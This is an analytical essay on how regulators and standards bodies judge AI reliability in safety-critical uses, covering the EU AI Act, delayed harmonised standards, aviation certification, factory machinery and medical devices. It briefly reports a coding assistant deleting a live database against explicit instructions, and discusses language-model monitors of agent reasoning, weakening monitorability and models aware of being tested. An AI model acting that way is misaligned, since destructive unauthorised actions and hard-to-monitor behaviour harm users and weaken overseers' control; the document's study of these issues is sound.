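Carchidi argues that current and foreseeable models are unsuitable for safety-critical systems that run without supervision. A model would need to be both accurate and consistent, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Carchidi draws on the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who holds that generative AI is neither, and that it can't reason well enough under uncertainty for any safety-critical system. Her main aim is to keep it out of weapon control. She also points out that the military spent 30 years developing drones, while companies sold generative AI without the usual testing in increasingly realistic conditions.

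Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Their study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

More optimistic people can point to how fast those models are improving. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours in seven months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes agents completing some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But these gains are in average success on work where a failed attempt does little harm. A researcher can discard the failures of an agent that fails 54 per cent of the time and still find it useful, but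 it would be useless as a flight controller.

A better argument for using these models relies on checks built around them. Shaw accepts that assurance about generative AI can only be probabilistic. She wants engineers to choose a combination of techniques for each product, and to require more confidence the more harmful a failure would be and the less likely people are to notice a problem in time. Variation between runs becomes useful if a sound checker can recognise a correct answer. With five attempts and such a checker, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9 per cent of its tasks instead of 34.4. For the block puzzles, a short conventional program can check a proposed plan move by move and reject it if any move is illegal, so the system may fail to produce a plan but won't carry out a bad one.

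Many tasks have no such checker, so developers often use a second language model to monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor and released the model anyway. OpenAI treated the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its makers intend, as the main safeguard.

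Carchidi and Cummings are right about a model that directly controls a dangerous machine. Their demand for identical outputs is too strict, though, because differences in wording between correct answers do no harm, and a model can repeat the same harmful mistake every time. It matters much more whether an independent check can stop a dangerous output before it takes effect. Carchidi's own remedy is similar. He wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical systems that combine learned models with explicit rules, which can guarantee correct results within a narrow domain.

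### What the EU and US rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, separately from its rules for high-risk products. Article 53 requires makers to document how they trained and tested the model, along with the results of its evaluations. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. For models that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires makers to run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Martino Lena explains that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

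These are process standards and set no maximum error rate. Makers can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, but Martino Lena objects that the Code lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted every refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but a maker that counted refusals as failures would report a lower success rate for the same behaviour. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where makers make such judgements and require every maker to state and justify its choice at each. That would make results easier to compare, but a company that builds a medical or industrial product on a model would still have to measure the failure rate in its own use.

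In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would set up evaluations of advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on those evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the evidence would have to exist by then. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could gather evidence themselves. Test awareness is hardest to account for when approval comes before release, because there are no records of real use to compare with the tests.

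## What general AI standards can and cannot demand

The EU's AI Act also has rules for finished products, and these come closer to governing how often a product may fail. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit or dispatching fire engines. It also classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under certain other EU laws. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy and robustness. Article 15 shows how much a general rule can demand, because it applies to AI safety components in lifts as well as to hiring tools.

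### What Article 15 requires

Under the Act, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which backups and fail-safe plans can help provide. If the system keeps learning after sale, the maker must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. The system must also resist deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

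Article 15 specifies neither a numerical threshold nor a metric, and the choice of metric can matter as much as the threshold. For the sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested, a maker could truthfully declare an AUC of 0.86 or 0.62, depending on whether it scored the model once per patient or hour by hour. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

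### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy, robustness and quality management. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text, and its experts join through their national organisations. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national organisations then normally hold a formal vote before publication.

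The standard gains special legal effect only if the Commission checks it against the Act, is satisfied, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a maker who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the maker does not comply.

Makers remain free to ignore the standard and show compliance in another way. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that few will want to, because such a maker has to defend its own method point by point and every assessor has to work through unfamiliar evidence. They also explain that "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, while "should" marks only a recommendation. An annex links the standard's clauses to the articles of the law they support.

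The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing draft standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. These criteria favour standards that measure products, and those standards have been the slowest to develop.

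### Who assesses whom

For most of the listed uses, makers assess their own systems. They compile the technical documentation, check the system and their quality management against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, called common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an inspection organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has designated as competent. An organisation that applies for designation must state which types of AI system it can assess, using the list in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and includes types such as systems that process images, text or sound.

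AI inside a product is assessed under the product's own procedure. For a medical device, for example, the notified body that checks the device also checks the AI Act's requirements. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. Some product laws let makers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. If no standard or common specification covered accuracy when the rules took effect, these makers would have to use a notified body.

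After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market.

### Why one error rate cannot fit every sector

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all sectors cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because the tolerable error depends on how much harm an error does. They give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in content moderation but not in medical diagnosis. For some systems, an error rate would hardly make sense. For example, a hiring tool ranks applicants, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done the job.

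AI is also usually one part of a larger system. The risk from a model that predicts equipment failures depends on how maintenance staff respond to its warnings, including whether they have learned to ignore them after repeated false alarms. Two factories could use the same model with the same accuracy and have very different accident rates.

A general standard can still set rules for how makers produce and present their evidence. Bisconti and Galisai want it to define families of tests and require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measurements. For models whose answers vary, they redefine reproducibility to mean that the measured properties stay stable under controlled changes, not that the outputs are identical. The standard would require this stability, and laboratories would report how much results vary between runs and between machines. The standard could also specify what logs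 and documentation must contain, and require makers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new assessment.

A second layer of standards, called profiles, would set the numerical limits for particular uses. A profile for hospital triage software could take a general test method and add a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of prevalence. A profile for railways could use the same method with different limits. Bisconti and Galisai warn that two layers create a gap in oversight, since the sector authority and the AI authority may each assume that the other is checking.

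### An evidence file for an emergency-call system

One example is a hypothetical tool that listens to emergency calls and flags those that probably report people trapped by a fire. The Act lists prioritising emergency calls as a high-risk use. The table shows what a general standard could require in the tool's evidence file and what the maker might enter.

| Required item | The maker's entry |
|---|---|
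| Purpose and operating domain | Flags calls about people trapped by fire, in German or English, in one regional control room |
| Hazards and safeguards | A missed call may delay a rescue and a false flag may divert a fire engine; a dispatcher also hears every call |
| Test method | 1,000 recorded calls about trapped people and 20,000 other calls, none of them used in training |
| Accuracy | Flags 96% of calls about trapped people (95% confidence interval about 95 to 97%) and 2% of other calls |
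| Results for groups | Flags 88% of the 100 test calls from people with a strong foreign accent (interval about 80 to 93%) |
| Variation | Between 95.6 and 96.3% in five repeats of the test |
| Logs | Recording, transcript, score, threshold, model version and the dispatcher's decision |
| Triggers for reassessment | Retraining, a new telephone system, or any month in which the tool flags under 2% or over 3% of calls |

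If the control room received 100,000 calls a year, 500 of them about trapped people, the tool would flag 480 of those 500 and miss 20. It would also raise 1,990 false flags, so about one flag in five would be correct. It would normally flag 2.5 per cent of all calls. Chance alone would rarely take a month's figure outside the range of 2 to 3 per cent, so such a month would suggest that the calls or the system had changed.

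The file shows that the tool does worse with foreign accents, and anyone with the recordings could repeat the test. But it does not establish whether 20 missed calls a year are acceptable, or whether 88 per cent is good enough for one group when the average is 96. That depends partly on how many such calls dispatchers would miss without the tool, and on whether they catch the ones it misses. The maker also does its own assessment for this use, so no outside body has to check the 96 per cent figure before the tool goes on sale.

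The draft European standard on risk management also leaves makers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a page about the draft by the German standards organisation DIN.

### The state of the standards

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to make the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft's public enquiry went well, it would skip the formal vote, and comments would wait for the standard's next edition. At JTC 21's plenary a month later, the Commission still had to press for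 the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The first of these standards was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, tied mainly to Article 17 of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference.

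The others are further behind. The risk management standard is planned for publication on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, and its German public enquiry ends on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Work on the accuracy and robustness draft began in September 2025, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists an English version dated January 2027. On 4 August 2026 the committee opened a separate project on accuracy alone, which the same framework lists as Part 4, with no draft yet.

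| Standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published, with legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft in public enquiry since May 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Draft in public enquiry since May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Draft exists; English version dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy (EN 18229-4) | Project opened in August 2026, no draft listed |

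The first standard to take effect governs how a maker organises its work, but the one that bears most directly on error rates has barely begun.

### Why the standards are late

That order suggests that technical difficulty is one cause. Standards need stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that AI has few such methods because outputs vary between runs, a small change in the data can sharply reduce performance, and models change after release. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main criticisms was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The committee also could not simply adopt the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission rejected it as a basis for Article 17 because it has a different purpose and a different concept of "risk".

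Technical difficulty cannot explain all the delays, because the logging draft is also late, and a standard on what to record needs no agreement on how to measure accuracy. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for this draft's enquiry and 28 May 2026 as the actual date, more than 15 months later. The risk management draft had the same due date and was almost as late. Procedure accounted for part of that delay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, which began only in May.

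The October 2025 measures offer a rough test of whether procedure was slowing the standards, since they removed procedural steps without solving any technical problem. The quality management standard came out nine months later, but its draft was already close to public enquiry when the boards met, so it might have appeared at about the same time anyway. The committee also had to work to changing requirements, because the Commission made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.

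### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The EU responded by postponing the deadlines. The Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to reduce burdens on business (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Regulation's stated reasons include late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

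Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives makers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when an update would make it safer. The Regulation also doesn't settle whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change in design.

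Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, so this sector too depends on the delayed drafts.

### The voluntary US framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, dividing the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that use it should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results apply beyond the conditions of its development. Like the European draft, it sets no acceptable level of risk. The framework is voluntary, requires no assessment and, unlike a European standard, creates no presumption of compliance.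 NIST may have finished it sooner partly because its wording had little legal effect.

### Paperwork or performance

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter object to the European approach in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They argue that lawmakers and standards committees gave up on real performance guarantees because they seemed too complex, and that an assessment without such guarantees creates a false impression of trust. A maker could document a poor test thoroughly, follow every procedure and still sell a system that fails too often.

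The testing company TÜV Austria has tried to show that an auditor can certify measured performance. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalogue that the company has been developing with scientific partners since 2019. The maker has to define the application domain statistically, precisely enough for someone to draw random samples from it. The scheme sets minimum performance requirements according to risk, and the auditors look for statistical evidence from independently drawn samples. Under such a scheme, the emergency-call tool's 960 correct flags in 1,000 calls would support a claim of at least 94 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not a claim of at least 95 per cent.

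The auditors' experience supports the critics. Common faults they found included test data that had leaked into training, vague definitions of the domain and missing controls for drift. Leaked test data can produce an excellent score even when the documentation is complete. But the catalogue sets its minimum separately for each application, so it doesn't refute the argument that a single limit cannot fit every sector. A certificate based on random samples is also subject to the 3/p rule, so it cannot establish the low failure rates required in aviation.

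Another objection concerns who makes the value judgements. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. Harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety, and the group asked whether private bodies should now write standards that affect fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) replied that it had required the committee to include a wide range of participants and to gather expertise on fundamental rights.

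The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, that the committees keep working documents confidential, and that industry's role was central because the work needs technical expertise. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, though this doesn't show who writes the text. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November, but suggested ways to make the process more open.

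In the risk management draft, the committee leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the maker instead of imposing its own values. The maker has a financial interest in the answer. If the Commission accepts the standard in this form, a maker that sets lenient criteria and documents them well could benefit from the presumption of conformity. Levy and Perl's proposed certificate avoids this by having a public authority set the limit.

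Defenders of process standards are right that fixed benchmark scores would be arbitrary or soon out of date, but their objection to fixed thresholds is much weaker for limits on harm. A pass mark based on the best image classifiers of 2020 would mean little now. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has outlasted several generations of technology because it sets how often people may die and lets engineers decide how to meet it. A limit on missed emergency calls would go out of date just as slowly. Choosing the number would require judgement, but so does leaving the choice to the maker, and a public authority would at least have to give its reasons openly.

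The National Academies committee wants makers to show that a system is safe before it comes into wide use. Formally, the AI Act does the same by requiring an assessment before sale. In practice, a maker that follows a cited standard has to show that it met the standard's requirements, and the authority then has to prove that the product falls short. Meeting those requirements is nearly the same as showing that the system is safe if they include a measured limit, but if they cover only procedure, a product can reach the market before anyone has shown that it fails rarely enough.

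Regulation 2026/1744 obliges the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. A committee working on one kind of product knows how that product's failures affect people, so it could set a maximum error rate, which JTC 21 cannot do for every sector at once.

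## Aviation and industrial machinery: fixed models and narrow conditions

Aviation regulators limit how often hardware may fail, but for software they prescribe how carefully the maker has to develop and check it. The main standard is DO-178C, which US and European regulators accept. It assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
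|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in every decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No requirements |

The last column describes structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Suppose a program warns the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. At level C, a test must trigger the warning. At level B, another test must leave it off. At level A, the tests must also show that changing only the altitude or only the gear position can switch the warning on or off. If some code never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. At the stricter levels, makers must also trace the code back to written requirements.

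Neither structural coverage nor tracing works on a neural network. Its program performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. The mistakes are in the weights, which a coverage tool treats as data. Tracing fails because no engineer can say which requirement a weight of 0.037 serves. The conflict is smallest at level D, which requires no structural coverage.

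### What EASA asks for instead

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by how it divides the work with people. Level 0 systems gather or analyse information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention at the time. This scale is separate from DO-178C's, and a system that a pilot can override could still cause a catastrophe.

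EASA wants "learning assurance" in place of line-by-line tracing, which means controlling the data and the training closely enough to find and correct errors in them. Engineers begin with requirements for the learned component and a declared operating domain. They collect data to cover that domain, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing. After training, they freeze the model and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the training machines. They then have to show that the conversion has not made the model worse. They also have to put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data, and keep records that link each version to its data and training run.

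Engineers judge the data and the test results against the operating domain. Yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center and others, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define that domain, and proposes a method. Without an agreed method, two makers of the same product could declare different domains and report accuracy figures that aren't comparable.

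According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first approve learned components only at level C or below, and only if engineers trained them on labelled examples before installation. A maker can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

Learning in flight is therefore excluded for now. The FAA likewise plans to begin with "learned" models, which stay fixed, rather than "learning" ones. Britain's military regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends fixed models for early uses. This is because if each aircraft in a fleet of 200 kept learning, the airline would soon have 200 different models, and the approval tests would no longer apply to any of them.

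EASA says it stops at level C because experience and accepted methods are lacking. This limit is also roughly where testing stops being feasible. A major failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, which would take 300,000 failure-free hours to show by the 3/p rule. Meeting the stricter limit for a hazardous failure would take 30 million failure-free hours to show.

### Where the rules stand

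EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft through aviation law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that public comments closed in March 2026. By 10 September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

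EASA's technical guidance is further ahead than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

The joint standard that both regulators hope to use is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have been working on it since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to fixed models trained on labelled examples, at level C or below. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

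The first version of the FAA's AI roadmap, published in 2024, gives no dates, whereas EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In one project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins submitted the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that existing processes can work for neural networks. It is good evidence for level D, where a wrong recommendation wastes some fuel and the pilot can ignore it, but hardly any for the higher levels.

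The FAA also objects to the draft standard on substance, because it concentrates on how makers develop a model rather than on how the finished model performs. The FAA expects makers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the installed system meets them. The FAA has the better argument, because a model developed carefully can still learn shortcuts, and the failure rates allowed at levels C and D are high enough to measure.

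### A simple monitor that can overrule the network

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a learned component in a more dangerous role without proving that it is reliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design called Simplex. A learned controller runs the machine while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. If the monitor detects any, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The monitor, the switch and the backup can all be conventional programs, so makers can trace and test them under DO-178C.

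The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. For a vehicle that must stop before a boundary, this means braking as soon as the remaining distance D satisfies

D ≤ v²/(2a) + vτ + e

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, τ the delay before the brakes take hold and e the possible error in the measured position.

### Dividing the failure target

Pai's analysis of a taxiing aid that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs shows how a target for a whole system becomes a target for a network. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared. At that speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres before the pilot brakes and 20 metres while braking. The system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign. In that time the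 network examines 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

The system misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more of the 12 images. If each image has an independent probability m of a miss, this happens with probability

Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ(1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ at m = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. To check the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a larger error, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 26,400 independent images.

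A miss rate of one image in ten is a far easier target than one sign in 5,000, but the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images on one approach in 1,000. The miss rate per image rises only from 10 to about 10.1 per cent, which would be within the margin, but the system now misses more than one sign in 1,000, over five times the limit. Testers therefore have to count missed signs on whole approaches as well as missed images.

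Pai's system has no monitor, because the pilot is the main safeguard. Suppose a maker wants the aircraft to taxi without a pilot, and the regulator permits it to pass a "No Entry" sign once in ten million encounters. The maker adds a monitor that compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of closed areas. With a brake delay of half a second and a position error of 5 metres, the formula gives a braking point 33 metres before the boundary. The system fails only if the network misses the sign and the monitor also fails. The regulator could divide the target between the network and the monitor in two ways.

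| Division | Network may miss | Monitor may fail after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both count | 2 in 10,000 signs | 5 in 10,000 times |
| Only the monitor counts | No limit | 1 in 10 million times |

If both the network and the monitor count, testing is feasible, since 15,000 encounters would be enough for the network and 6,000 for the monitor. If only the monitor counts, nobody can test it enough as a whole, so the maker would have to rely on DO-178C for its software and on known failure rates for its receiver and brakes, as aircraft makers do now. The network's reliability would then no longer matter for safety, though a network that missed many signs would cause a lot of sudden braking.

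The easier division is valid only if the monitor works in the cases where the network fails. The monitor will miss an area that the airport closed an hour ago if nobody has updated the map. If 1 per cent of signs mark such areas, the monitor fails at least 1 per cent of the time, and the system passes about 20 signs in ten million encounters instead of one. The monitor also depends on an assumed rate of braking. On ice that cuts the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 60 metres to stop, so braking at 33 metres is too late. A monitor always set for ice would be safe, but on dry days it would stop the aircraft far from the boundary.

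### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

An aircraft that is taxiing can stop. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The paper assigns the system level A, whether or not a person can override it. The study was sponsored by the FAA but isn't FAA policy.

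Three cameras each feed a neural network, which calculates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. Paul and colleagues assign each part a safety duty but not a failure rate. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data, and the network has to be accurate on the images that pass. The flight management system, a conventional computer that receives all three results, has to report a failure if they differ for ten cycles in a row. This check is meant for errors that no filter can catch, where an image looks ordinary but the network still gets it wrong. If all three networks make the same mistake, however, their results match and the computer raises no alarm.

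The hazard analysis rates the loss of steering data as catastrophic, just like wrong steering data. When the filters reject the images from all three cameras, the aircraft gets no steering data instead of data that might be wrong, which is no safer at high speed on a runway. The design needs another way to steer, such as a pilot or a radio guidance beam.

Narrowing the operating domain would help, but the system could then be used in fewer conditions. The study's example network was trained on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, and its error at night was four to six times as large as in the other conditions. A maker could exclude night landings and report much better accuracy. The aircraft would then need another way to land after dark.

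### Machines in factories

Industrial engineers have long protected people from machines they don't fully trust. For example, a robot arm may work behind a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when someone reaches through. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on such control equipment working correctly, and its basic standard is IEC 61508. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in these systems that classifies each use of AI by its role.

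| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system while it runs | A network that stops the arm when it sees a hand |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that drafts the safety controller's code |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it | A planner that moves the arm close to people |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept from affecting it | A network that counts finished boxes |

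The report subdivides levels A and B by whether the AI can lead to automated decisions. EASA treats development tools similarly to level B. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool itself may not need approval.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts AI by whether engineers know how to assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, which could include a decision tree small enough to read. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. A large vision network could arguably belong to class II or class III, depending on how low its failure rate must be. If it is in class III, a maker has no accepted way to justify using it to stop the arm, but could still use it to count boxes.

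The risk at Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a light curtain fails to stop the arm once in every 1,000 times that someone reaches in. If someone reaches in once a year, the expected wait for an accident is 1,000 years. If a learned planner moves the arm so unpredictably that people reach in every day, the expected wait falls to less than three years, even though the light curtain is as reliable as before. The maker therefore has to measure how often the planner's behavior causes the light curtain to be triggered.

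ISO and IEC planned the technical report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, as a technical specification. Unlike a technical report, which can only inform, a technical specification can set requirements that a maker has to meet. The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The EU still has to write its own AI requirements for machinery.

### What the restrictions cost

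Monitors suit factories because stopping is usually safe there and simple sensors can detect the danger. An exception is an arm that has pinned someone to a wall, which must let go rather than freeze. Monitors are much less useful when only a network can recognise the danger. A light curtain can detect something crossing a line, but not that a learned inspection system has approved a cracked turbine blade. If a simple program could recognise the crack, the maker would not need the network. The taxiing monitor avoids this problem only because a map contains most of the information on the signs.

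The limit at level C also excludes functions that could save lives. Makers can often provide part of the benefit with a system that only advises the pilot, who can still see a sign when the system gives no warning of it. But if pilots come to rely on the warnings and stop looking for signs, a missed sign is no longer a minor failure, and the maker has developed the system to too low a level.

The case for an exception is strongest in emergencies. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, which crashed in 2005 after its pilots became incapacitated. Suppose this happens once in ten million flight hours, and a learned system can then land the aircraft 99 times in 100. Crashes in which the system was needed and failed would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets aviation's strictest numerical limit. Without the system, everyone on board would almost certainly die. Testers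 could show a failure rate of 1 in 100 with about 300 landings. The maker would still have to prove that the system cannot take over from a healthy crew, which a conventional switch can ensure. A ban on learned components at levels A and B would exclude this system along with the dangerous ones, so regulators could sensibly relax it for emergency landing first.

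## Medical devices: approving changes in advance and monitoring use

Aviation regulators plan to allow learned components first where a failure would do limited harm, but medicine already uses them in large numbers. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The National Academies committee points out that medicine relies on a responsible doctor, whereas in many other safety-critical fields a system should be safe without a person stepping in.

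The FDA's list gives an approximate count of AI devices. The agency finds them by searching public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, and the latest decision on the September list dates from 29 June, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 76 per cent were for radiology.

### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance test results. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route, called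 De Novo, and then serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices, in Class III, need full approval, which requires clinical evidence.

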